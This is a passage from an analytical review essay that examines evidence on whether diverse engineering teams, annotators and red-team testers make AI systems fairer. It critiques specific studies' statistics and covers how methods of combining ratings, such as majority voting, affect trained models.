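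The effect of biased data probably carries over best to AI systems that train models. A system that trains a model on a skewed sample will reproduce the skew unless it checks for the problem or someone asks it to. The benefit from longer hours may be smaller when extra work takes a person little time. Technical guidance may work better, because an AI system can apply a correction that most of the engineers in the experiment left unused. These are guesses, and they apply mainly to models that predict a number with a known right answer, because many harmful chatbot answers have no true score to compare them with.

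People still make many of the decisions about what to predict, which data to use, which groups to test and when to release a model. Cowgill and colleagues made most of these decisions in advance, so Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's objection matters more now than it did when engineers wrote most code by hand. A new version of the experiment could give mixed and uniform teams an open-ended problem and the same AI system, and compare what the teams asked it to build and test.

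## Do mixed groups notice more fairness risks when they plan a system?

Diversity should matter most while a team is planning a system, before it has chosen the goal, data and measures. In an experiment published in March 2026, student pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member rejected more unfair features of a planned loan system than heterosexual pairs did. But they also gave top priority to fewer features that promote fairness, and both differences could be due to chance. Developers at one software company told interviewers that diverse teams spot more bias, but the interviewers didn't compare the work of diverse and uniform teams.

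### A loan system with 24 possible features

*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 software engineering and computer science students planned an AI system to help a bank assess credit risk and approve loans. The researchers paired the students at random. Each pair spent about an hour discussing 24 possible features and rating them from 1 (very low priority, or do not implement) to 4 (high priority).

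Eight features promoted fairness, eight risked unfairness and eight were neutral. For example, one feature would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny, and another would automate document checks. Before the experiment, three reviewers from software engineering, human–computer interaction and the social sciences classified the features independently, then discussed and reworded them until all three agreed.

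After the task, each student privately filled in a form about their own characteristics. In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in the other 14 both students identified as heterosexual. The table shows the average number of features per pair.

| Decision | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Heterosexual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected (rated 1), out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority (rated 4), out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
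| Combined score: the two rows above, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Risky features rated 2 or 3 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Fair features rated 2 or 3 | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Errors: fair features rated 1 or risky features rated 4 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

LGBTQ-diverse pairs did better on one part of the combined score, rejecting about one more risky feature per pair, but heterosexual pairs did better on the other, giving top priority to more of the fair features. Perhaps the LGBTQ-diverse pairs were stricter about everything. Ratings of the eight neutral features would help check this, because stricter pairs should rate those lower too, but the published results don't include them.

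The scoring also gives no credit for a lot of reasonable behaviour, such as rating a risky feature 2, meaning low priority. Magalhães and colleagues attribute middle ratings of 2 or 3 to careful thought when LGBTQ-diverse pairs gave them to fair features, but to hesitation when heterosexual pairs gave them to risky features. Either interpretation could be right, but the ratings alone don't justify interpreting the two groups differently.

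### The missing advantage in errors

Magalhães and colleagues report that LGBTQ-diverse pairs made slightly fewer errors, 2.15 per pair compared with 2.29. This doesn't fit the rest of their table. Every fair or risky feature that a pair rated was a right decision, a middle rating or an error. If every pair rated all 16 of these features, the errors are whatever remains after subtracting the other two:

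LGBTQ-diverse pairs: 16 − 6.92 − 5.54 − 1.31 = 2.23

Heterosexual pairs: 16 − 6.50 − 5.00 − 2.29 = 2.21

So the advantage disappears. Missing ratings would lower these figures, which could explain why the reported average for LGBTQ-diverse pairs is 2.15 (28 errors in total instead of 29). But they can't explain the average of 2.29 for heterosexual pairs, which means 32 errors when the other rows allow at most 31. The same number appears in the row for risky features with middle ratings, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place.

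The same subtraction shows how often pairs made the most serious mistake in this task, giving a risky feature top priority. LGBTQ-diverse pairs did so in 19 of 104 ratings and heterosexual pairs in 20 of 112, or about 18% for both groups. The difference between the groups was in how often they rejected a risky feature outright rather than giving it a middle rating.

### Does diversity "promote" fairness?

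The word "promotes" in the paper's title implies that diversity caused a difference, but the experiment can't establish that there was one. Magalhães and colleagues ran no significance test because they considered the sample too small, and they describe their results as trends. (They nevertheless call the difference in errors "not statistically significant", which only a test could show.)

The published averages are enough for a rough test. LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected 65% of risky features and heterosexual pairs 54%. If all the ratings were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. For the gap in combined scores, that probability is nearly 60%. If the LGBTQ-diverse pairs had made five or six fewer right decisions out of 208, their combined score would have matched the heterosexual pairs'. Ratings by the same pair probably aren't independent,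 so one strict pair could account for much of the lead in rejecting risky features.

The absence of a clear difference is weak evidence too. With 13 pairs in one group and 14 in the other, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.1 standard deviations or more. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen LGBTQ-diverse pair would outscore a randomly chosen heterosexual pair 78% of the time. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with 400 engineers could detect a gap between women and men less than a third as large.

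Another doubt is that the researchers chose which characteristic to compare only after the task. The form covered gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and socioeconomic background, and they chose sexual orientation because it split the pairs into two groups of similar size. That reason is unrelated to the results, so it doesn't suggest that they searched for the most flattering comparison. But they had no hypothesis in advance, and another characteristic might have given a different answer. They plan to examine gender next and then ethnicity.

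Magalhães and colleagues also had a good reason to ask students about their sexual orientation only after pairing them, since asking earlier would have put pressure on some to disclose it. But they acknowledge that this left other characteristics unevenly distributed between the two kinds of pair. If the LGBTQ-diverse pairs also included more women, for example, gender could explain some of the difference. The researchers add that students interested in fairness may have been more likely to volunteer, and that the results may not apply to professionals.

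### A mixed pair, or a pair with one concerned member?

Even a large and certain difference would not have shown that mixing people helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LGBTQIA+ student working alone would reject six of the eight risky features and a heterosexual student would reject four. If they work as a pair and compromise on five, they reject more than two heterosexual students would (four) but fewer than two LGBTQIA+ students would (six). The mixed pair does better than the heterosexual pair because of the LGBTQIA+ student's own views, not because its members differ.

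To tell whether an effect comes from mixing LGBTQIA+ students with others or simply from including LGBTQIA+ students, researchers need a third group of pairs in which both students are LGBTQIA+. Magalhães and colleagues counted such pairs as diverse, so the label "LGBTQ-diverse" follows the normic concept of diversity (the presence of people outside the dominant group) rather than the egalitarian concept (an even mix). If about 28% of the students were LGBTQIA+, random pairing would typically produce the 13 diverse pairs they found, and about two of those would contain two LGBTQIA+ students.

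*Gender and Performance in Collaboration* (Coveney, Bago d'Uva and García-Gómez, 2025) compares grades in an economics course that paired students at random. All-male pairs got significantly lower grades than mixed pairs, but all-female pairs also outperformed all-male pairs. Having a woman on the team seems to have mattered, but it is much less clear that mixing genders did. Without the all-female pairs for comparison, the result would have looked like a benefit of diversity.

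The loan experiment recorded only joint ratings, but it could have tested mixing if each student had rated the features alone before the discussion and again after it. The researchers could then have compared heterosexual students who got an LGBTQIA+ partner with those who got a heterosexual one. This would have been a randomised comparison, because partners were assigned at random. It would also have protected privacy equally well, since the students could still have filled in the form at the end.

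Some students may not have known their partner's sexual orientation, because the form was private. Laboratory studies of information elaboration suggest that people prepare more carefully when they know a partner belongs to another group. Students who didn't know of the difference couldn't have prepared more carefully because of it, so any effect in their pairs is more likely to have come from what the LGBTQIA+ student said.

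Which explanation is right affects whom to hire, even if a company only wants more objections to unfair features. If the extra objections come from one member's concern about discrimination, a heterosexual colleague who shares that concern could raise them too, while an LGBTQIA+ colleague who doesn't share it would not.

### What the pairs wrote

The students also explained their decisions in writing. Magalhães and colleagues found that LGBTQ-diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion and discrimination, while heterosexual pairs were more pragmatic and weighed fairness against profit, legal limits and technical needs. LGBTQ-diverse pairs also described more debate. One pair recalled agreeing on rules for breaking ties, while a heterosexual pair wrote that its discussions had been "smooth".

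The theory of information elaboration predicts more debate in mixed groups, but four of the 14 heterosexual pairs preferred not to comment on how they had worked together, so the comparison of discussions is based on few accounts. The two groups' reasons also overlapped. One LGBTQ-diverse pair looked for features that would lower the bank's risks and increase its profit, and one heterosexual pair put human rights first.

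The task covers only part of planning. The researchers wrote the features, so the students only had to recognise risks in the descriptions they were given. On a real project, someone first has to realise that a harmless-looking feature might hurt people, or that a feature is missing. Personal experience may help more with that than with judging a proposal to scrutinise poor neighbourhoods, which most people can see is dubious.

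### Describing the users to the team

Magalhães and colleagues adapted their task from an experiment that changed what students read instead of whom they worked with. In *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability* (2024), Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues asked 79 computer science students to prioritise 27 features of a facial recognition system for a shopping mall. The features included an antisocial one that would let shop owners track where customers went after leaving the shop, and a prosocial one that would identify people in distress so that staff could help.

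The researchers randomly assigned the students to receive personas, a map of everyone the system might affect, both, or neither. The personas were deliberately diverse fictional users with pictures, backgrounds and goals. Students with personas alone gave antisocial features an average priority of 1.98 on the same scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.46 for students with neither aid. The personas reduced the odds of a higher rating by a statistically significant 58% (p = 0.009). They had no clear effect on ratings of prosocial features, and the map had no clear effect on ratings of either kind.

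This suggests that a uniform team can get some of the benefit proponents expect from diversity by reading about people unlike its members. Because the researchers assigned the personas at random, this evidence is stronger than the evidence about LGBTQIA+ pair members. But only 16 students received personas alone, after seven of the 23 assigned to that group didn't turn up or withdrew. Each group also worked in its own room, so anything unusual in one room could look like an effect of the materials. Students who received both personas and the map didn't differ significantly from those who received neither, although their average rating (2.15) leaned the same way.

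A persona can represent only what its author knows about the people it describes. If nobody involved knows that a loan system will confuse applicants who have changed their name, that problem won't appear in any persona. An applicant or colleague who has changed their name might point it out. Nobody has yet compared personas with a mixed team on the same task.

### Who notices skewed training data?

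The best recent evidence that personal background affects whether people notice fairness risks comes from a study of individuals. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar ran three online experiments with 769 people in total. They showed participants training images for a system that recognises emotions in faces, then asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. In one version, all the happy faces were White and all the sad faces were Black, so a model could learn to predict emotion from race.

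Most participants noticed no bias in the data, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. The third experiment used five versions of the training data with equal numbers of Black and White participants. One version swapped the happy and sad groups, and two had faces of only one race. Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when the data showed Black people as unhappy.

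The researchers couldn't randomise participants' race, but they did randomise the data. Black participants' advantage in noticing bias depended on the images, which suggests that they were reacting to how the data portrayed their own group. If they were simply more suspicious of AI, they should have reported more bias whatever the images showed.

This is limited support for including people from the groups a system might harm on the team that plans it. A Black colleague may be more likely to object to data that portray Black people badly, but the team can't count on her to notice every other skew. Participants were much better at seeing bias once the system made more mistakes on Black faces than on White ones. Any team, mixed or not, could therefore benefit from building a rough model early and showing everyone its error rates by group. The participants were members of the public, however,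 and developers who work with data every day might notice more.

Other controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 are less relevant to this question. *Effects of team diversity on individual performance and voice* (Contreras, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the London School of Economics experiment with mostly female student teams, which worked on policy problems rather than planning AI systems. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) covers three decision tasks, including one on whether people take more risks to avoid a loss. Groups that were more diverse in demographics, disposition, experience or political attitudes were not consistently more or less biased, though in some human groups, more diversity was associated with slightly more disagreement. "Bias" here means errors of judgment about things like risk, and a group that made none of these errors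 could still design an unfair loan system.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to mixed and uniform groups and asked them to find fairness risks in a planned AI system on their own.

### What developers on four AI teams believe

For *The role of team diversity in AI systems development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhães interviewed 25 people at a large software company in Brazil and Portugal in June and July 2024, three of them in writing. The participants worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, language models for education, and facial recognition for a cosmetics company.

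The researchers sorted the answers into six roles that diversity can play:

| Role of diversity | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Bringing perspectives that reveal bias | A deaf team member led colleagues to rethink how people would use the system |
| Encouraging empathy | Working with people from other backgrounds made developers question default assumptions |
| Countering systemic discrimination | A team without racial diversity may be slow to notice that a model fails on dark skin |
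| Making decisions more inclusive | Planning to include people with reduced mobility in the team led to fairer training data |
| Combining expertise on complex bias | A team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin |
| Acting as a safeguard | Fairness reviews had more substance when the reviewers were diverse |

The deaf colleague is the most convincing example. One developer said that having someone from the deaf community on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Deaf people would use the translator, so this colleague had relevant knowledge that hearing developers probably lacked. This is a good argument for including future users, but it doesn't imply that a gay or Black colleague would have helped with sign language. The team also may not have needed to hire someone to get this knowledge, because regular tests with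 deaf users might have prompted the same changes.

Many of the other answers are predictions. One developer said, "If there's no diversity, decisions might favor certain groups." Another thought that an all-White team might miss racial bias. Of the 25 people, 20 were White, four were mixed-race and one was Black, so these teams had limited experience of the racial diversity that some members recommended. The vitiligo example is a real improvement, but the published account doesn't link it to a team member with the condition or to anyone else's background.

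Interviews like these are good evidence of how developers think diversity works. They can also uncover mechanisms that researchers hadn't considered, and a reliable account of one event shows that such events can happen. But interviews can't show how often they happen or whether diversity was the reason. A developer who remembers a deaf colleague raising a problem can't observe what the team would have done without her. Developers on a uniform team also can't report biases they never noticed, and those on a diverse team may forget the ones they missed.

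The questions also invited positive answers. The interviewers asked for examples of diversity helping to identify a bias and helping to mitigate one, but the published guide includes no question about times when it had failed or caused trouble. No participant reported conflict or tension, although studies of other software teams often find both. The researchers suggest that participants may have given socially acceptable answers because the topic was fairness and they weren't anonymous to the interviewer.

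### Uniform teams as a "bias smell"

Programmers call a pattern that often signals a deeper problem, such as duplicated code, a "code smell". *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spínola, August 2026) extends the idea to fairness with six warning signs: an oversimplified view of the setting in which people will use a system, unbalanced data, unsuitable performance measures, unsystematic testing, too little awareness of how users differ, and a homogeneous team.

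This evidence is almost certainly the same as the interview study's, so it does not independently confirm that study. Both papers describe 25 people from the same four projects, interviewed between the same dates, and the participants' gender, ethnicity, jobs and education match exactly. Some quotations are also nearly identical, although they have different participant numbers. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) also describes interviews from four projects that include a sign-language translator, so it probably doesn't add evidence from another company.

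The overlap also makes it unclear whether developers brought up homogeneous teams unprompted when asked for signs of bias, which would suggest that the problem was prominent in their own work. The interview guide in the bias-smells paper has no direct question about team diversity, but the guide in the other paper has repeated questions about it. If both papers draw on the same interviews, the developers may have been answering one of those questions.

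De Souza Santos and colleagues also observed two of the company's Slack groups, with 77 and 30 members, and read test documents from the oil and gas project. But on homogeneous teams, they quote only interviews. The four quotations give general opinions about what diverse or homogeneous teams tend to do, and none describes a fault that a particular homogeneous team missed.

Some of the other smells are easier to check. One developer described how a model trained on unbalanced data can reach 90% accuracy while getting an entire class wrong. A team can look for this by counting the examples and calculating the error rate in each class, then collect more data and test again. A team of five men is a smell that is just as easy to detect, but nobody knows how much more likely its model is to be biased, or whether replacing one of the men would help.

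The researchers call bias smells possible warning signs, not proof that a system is unfair, and they plan surveys and quantitative studies to test them. To test whether a homogeneous team is a warning sign, a quantitative study would need to compare many projects that differ in their mix of people but use similar data and face similar deadlines. If the homogeneous teams' models didn't have larger gaps in error rates between groups of users, a homogeneous team would be a poor warning sign, even if many developers believed otherwise.

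## Does it matter who labels the data and tests the model?

The people who label data and rate answers affect the model, but in experiments so far their effect is small, and smaller than the effect of how developers combine the ratings. In the main study, from 2025, models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's. Using every rating instead of a majority vote made more than twice as much difference.

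### How people's judgments get into a model

A team usually needs other people's judgments to build and test an AI system. For a classifier, such as a filter for abusive comments, annotators label examples and the model learns to reproduce the labels. For a chatbot, annotators rate answers or pick the better of two, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. To test a model, red teamers try to provoke bad behaviour, and annotators judge whether they succeeded.

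Most of the people who label data and test models are contractors or crowdworkers, not members of the engineering team. The two groups can differ a lot. Women, for example, are much more common among annotators than among engineers. Studies of raters are therefore evidence about diversity in the wider workforce, but they don't show what would happen if a company hired different engineers. Engineers still write the raters' instructions and decide what to do with the answers.

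### Do different people give different ratings?

Ratings of harm vary with people's beliefs and, less consistently, with their demographic group. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked 641 people to rate a few posts for toxicity and 173 people to rate a larger set. People who held more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Two later datasets let researchers make similar comparisons for chatbots. For DICES (2023), 173 people in the US and India rated the safety of 990 conversations, and 123 people in the US rated another 350. For PRISM (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, and which models ranked highest depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted.

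Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each person read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender and rated them on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (how well the response recognises the user's feelings). Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. Black participants rated emotional awareness higher than White participants did, and conservatives rated it higher than liberals did.

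The paper describes men's ratings as "18% less toxic", but 18% is the reduction in the odds of a higher toxicity rating. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. By the same calculation, if half of White participants agreed that a response showed emotional awareness, about 59% of Black participants would. Many other comparisons showed no clear difference. For example, Black and White participants gave similar toxicity ratings, as did liberals and conservatives.

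*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in a survey of 1,000 people about fairness in content moderation. Each person read 20 pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as Catholics and women, and said whether it would be unfair to delete only one of them. Age, education and politics predicted people's own answers, but gender and race did not.

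### A group's average and a person's rating

Even when groups really differ, knowing a rater's group may help very little in predicting their view. If 60% of women and 52% of men find a comment toxic, the best guess is that any given rater finds it toxic, whatever their gender. Inferring a person's view from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic information helps a model predict individual ratings. They compared three models on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people. The first learned each person's habits separately. The second also had a component for each gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation. The third had the same components, but the researchers shuffled people among the groups at random.

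Using the raters' real demographic groups did not significantly improve the model's predictions. On a scale up to 100, the model's score for predicting women's ratings was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups. One reason may be that the models already had about 20 ratings from each person, which were probably more informative than the person's gender. Demographics could still help when a rater is new or when the comments attack the rater's own group.

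Other evidence suggests that gender often matters little. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, by Biester, Sharma and colleagues, found no significant gender differences in how people labeled text in four tasks, according to Orlikowski and colleagues. People of the same gender also disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and got 0.38 among both women and men.

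Who labels the data could still affect the finished model. A model trained on thousands of pooled ratings learns averages, so a gap between groups of raters could shift its behaviour even if the gap is too small to predict one person's answer.

### What happens to 20 objections out of 100?

Suppose 80 of 100 raters find a message harmless and 20 find it harmful. A majority vote labels it "harmless", the same as a message that nobody objected to. Averaging labels it 0.2, and the model learns to predict that about 20% of people would object. A platform that removes messages only when that predicted share is above 50% would still keep this one, but it could choose a lower threshold.

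When each group is scored separately, the result also depends on who objected. Suppose 20 of the raters belong to the minority the message is about. The table shows two ways to get 20 objections.

| Method | 12 of 20 minority raters and 8 of 80 others object | 4 of 20 minority raters and 16 of 80 others object |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | Harmless |
| Average | 20% harmful | 20% harmful |
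| Separate group scores | Minority 60%, others 10% | Minority 20%, others 20% |
| Average of the two group scores | 35% harmful | 20% harmful |

Only the last two methods distinguish a message that most of the minority finds harmful from one that a fifth of everyone finds harmful. *MOS-Bias* (2026), a paper on ratings of speech quality, also warns that simple averages can hide differences between groups of raters.

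Suppose instead that the company changes whom it recruits, and that 60% of minority raters and 10% of the others object, as in the first column. The average objection rate rises from 10% with no minority raters to 35% with an even split. The majority vote is "harmless" in both cases, and changes only if minority raters make up more than 80% of the panel. A company that keeps only the majority vote could therefore spend a lot on recruiting diverse raters and lose nearly all the information they added.

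Real panels are often much smaller. If three people rate each message and each has a 20% chance of objecting, at least two will object about 10% of the time, so majority voting roughly halves the objections rather than removing them all. Small panels also can't reliably score each message by group. Even with 20 minority raters, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer that most raters know. If 80 of 100 raters see a stop sign in a photograph, the other 20 are probably mistaken. Majority voting works less well when raters disagree because a message affects them differently.

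### A chatbot can lose the minority view later

Even if the ratings preserve a minority's view, training can remove it. Developers often train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers with a high reward. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards. If 80 of 100 raters prefer A, r_A − r_B is ln 4, or about 1.39. In theory, training multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives A rather than B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where β sets how strongly the developers hold the chatbot to its original behaviour.

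Suppose the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often. If β = 1, it will give A four times as often as B after training, which matches the raters. If β = 0.1, it will give A about a million times as often (4¹⁰). The reward model recorded the 20 dissenters correctly, but users will almost never see B, the answer those raters preferred.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) sets out three alternatives. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a perspective on request, or give each answer about as often as people in a given population would. Few researchers have trained models to match human values in this last way, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026).

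*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Instructing the models to take a group's perspective wasn't enough to fix this.

Developers can also replace many human ratings with those of an AI model, which may make the ratings even less varied. Ali and colleagues cite research that found much less variation in preferences among 21 language models than among 15,000 people in five countries. If an AI model does the rating, recruiting more diverse annotators won't help much, and the people who write the model's instructions matter more.

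### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues examined how differences between raters affect the finished models. They took seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and little or no safety training, then trained separate versions on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce responses that raters scored higher and less likely to produce those they scored lower.

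An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the new models' answers. The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

| Comparison | Quality | Difference in score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

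These differences are statistically significant but small. For comparison, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242. The researchers also focused on qualities that the groups had rated differently, so a typical comparison would probably show a smaller difference. Training on one group's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on its emotional awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity. On a general knowledge test, three models did better when trained on White participants' ratings and four did better when trained on Black participants' ratings, so neither group's ratings made models consistently more accurate.

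The statistics also make the evidence look stronger than it is. All seven models learned from the same people's ratings. Only 138 participants were Black, and they gave at most five ratings of emotional awareness each, or 690 in total. Testing seven models shows that these ratings have a consistent effect, but not that ratings from another 138 Black participants would have the same effect. A good check, which the four experiments don't include, would be to split the raters into random groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues did, and see how much the resulting models differ.

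### Better by whose standard?

Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Generous rating alone doesn't explain this, because DPO uses only which of two responses was rated higher. More likely, these participants preferred somewhat different responses, and GPT-4o-mini rated that kind of response lower.

If so, the result shows that models trained on White or liberal raters' ratings come closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness, not that those raters produce better models. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with two human experts' on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but the experts may apply the same standard. They didn't ask new Black and White participants to rate the finished models. Black users might prefer the model trained on Black raters' ratings, even though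 it scored lower.

The same problem affects any claim that diverse raters improve a chatbot. Cowgill and colleagues could compare their engineers' predictions with real maths scores, but emotional awareness has no objective score to compare against. Researchers therefore have to decide whose opinion counts before they can say which model is better.

### How much does the method of combining ratings matter?

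Ali and colleagues also trained models on all raters' toxicity ratings, combined in five different ways. They had 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, about three per response. The number of labels in the table can be calculated from those figures and the share of responses on which raters disagreed (about 85%).

| Method | Labels left | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
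| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | About 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, while switching from men's to women's ratings reduced it by 0.035. The choice of training method mattered more. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

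They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The first point seems right, but the experiment is weak evidence for the second. With three raters and a five-point scale, all three often give different answers, and a random choice then decides the "majority". That may be why majority voting did little better than using one rater. Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating, probably because it uses information from all the raters. The poor result for unanimous ratings could be due to how few were left.

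The researchers also didn't measure whose views each method preserved. To show that majority voting silences a minority, they would have to compare how well each finished model fits that minority's ratings.

### Giving each group equal weight

Lerner and colleagues came closer to that test. They trained classifiers on labels from one demographic group at a time to predict answers to their question about deleting comments, then checked how well each classifier predicted every group's labels. To get enough data, they used people's guesses about what the average American would say, not those people's own opinions.

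The classifier trained on a group's own labels usually wasn't the best at predicting that group's labels. In predicting women's labels, the classifier trained on women's labels scored 62.0% and the one trained on men's scored 62.7%, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. For people aged 38 or over, the classifier trained on their own age group's labels scored 59.1% and the one trained on younger people's scored 62.9%. Some groups' labels were easier to predict whatever the training data. Training on a group's labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will represent that group well.

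The researchers then combined the classifiers' predictions by vote, giving each group's classifier one vote regardless of how many labels the group had supplied. Compared with a single classifier that gave every label equal weight, voting was significantly more accurate for 9 of 24 subgroups, such as White Democratic women aged 38 or over, and significantly less accurate for none.

This improvement may come from equal representation, but it could also come from combining several models, which reduces random errors even when the models learn from similar people's labels. Results also improved for some of the largest subgroups, which were already well represented, and that fits the second explanation. To separate the two, the researchers could have compared this vote with a vote among classifiers trained on random groups of raters.

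### Letting raters talk to each other

Raters could also combine their views by discussing them. *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2020) tested this in two randomised experiments. In the first, 392 crowdworkers sorted artificial faces into two styles that differed in skin colour and hair colour. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to be trained to notice one of these features. This let them randomise how the workers differed, which is impossible with gender or ethnicity.

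Some workers then did the task alone and others in random pairs, with up to two minutes to discuss each question. Workers in mixed pairs were slightly more accurate than those who worked alone, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). They were no more accurate than workers whose partner had learned to notice the same feature (p = 0.956).

In the second experiment, 331 workers decided whether political statements were facts or opinions. Their accuracy did not differ significantly whether they worked alone, with a political ally or with an opponent. There was reason to expect an opponent to help, because people tend to label a statement as factual when it suits their side.

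The discussions were short, about three messages per question, and some workers didn't understand their partner's explanations. Longer discussions might have helped. The title of a later study, *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, makes the opposite claim about labelling political content, so the effect may depend on the task. Neither of Duan and colleagues' experiments tested demographic diversity.

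### Matching testers to the people at risk

Developers can also choose testers from the group that a model might harm. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind with 313 people in the US, who produced and judged 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. For attacks meant to produce hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions named a target group by gender, race or both, such as Black women. The researchers planned for members of the target group to carry out half of these attacks. Members of the group usually judged the results, but the researchers also collected judgments from outsiders for comparison.

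Group members were not significantly better at making the chatbot break the rule they were testing. They succeeded in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%. This suggests that people don't need to share the target's identity to find such faults, at least when the instructions already specify the target and the kind of harm. The experiment couldn't show whether group members would have thought of more harms on their own.

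Group members did judge the results more strictly. They said the chatbot had broken the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the rates were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. (The paper gives outsiders' combined rate as 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Since both separate rates are 41%, the combined rate should be 41% too, against 45% for group members.)

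Group members also more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often flagged a chatbot that failed to challenge a user's offensive claim. Standpoint theory would predict that group members notice harms others miss, but stricter judgments aren't necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues also argue that the people affected have a more legitimate claim to decide what counts as an offence against them, which is an argument about fairness rather than accuracy.

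Their procedure shows how developers can preserve such judgments. Two annotators each gave a rating and explained it. If they clearly disagreed, a third read both explanations before giving another rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. For attacks on a demographic group, the third annotator normally came from that group too, so outsiders couldn't outvote its members. If the same people had been on a large mixed panel that decided by majority vote, many of their extra objections would never have reached the developers.

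## Do concerns raised inside a team change the product?

Concerns raised inside a team sometimes change the product, but many people in technology companies report noticing a problem and failing to get it fixed. Whether a problem gets fixed seems to depend less on who noticed it than on who controls the release and what a fix would cost. There is evidence that a model can improve a lot when its developer acts on a bias test, but in the clearest examples, outside researchers ran the test.

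One consultant found that the response to his concerns depended heavily on the customer. A client asked him to round down the GPS coordinates of homes in a program that checked whether they qualified for insurance. He realised that this would wrongly exclude some homes, and he cared partly because he had lost belongings in a flood. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" for homes near a boundary, so that somebody could check them. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. On another project, he reported a fault in software for construction cranes. There had recently been several well-publicised crane accidents, and the company investigated and traced the fault to a data-entry error.

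Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) interviewed him and 20 other software engineers for *It's about power*. In the insurance case, his personal experience helped him see a risk, as supporters of diversity would expect, but he had no power to remove it.

### How often does a concern get through?

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, not all of whom worked on AI. Of these, 123 reported ethical issues in their employer's software, such as careless handling of personal data. The survey then asked them what they could do about these issues.

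| Question | Share answering "rarely" or "never" |
|---|---|
| Were you able to intervene? | 25% of 121 people |
| Did you give your views to more senior colleagues? | 19% of 122 |
| Did giving your views influence the final product? | 27% of 116 |

Most people therefore thought they had at least some influence. But they were judging their own success, and "influence" could mean anything from a cancelled feature to a reworded privacy notice.

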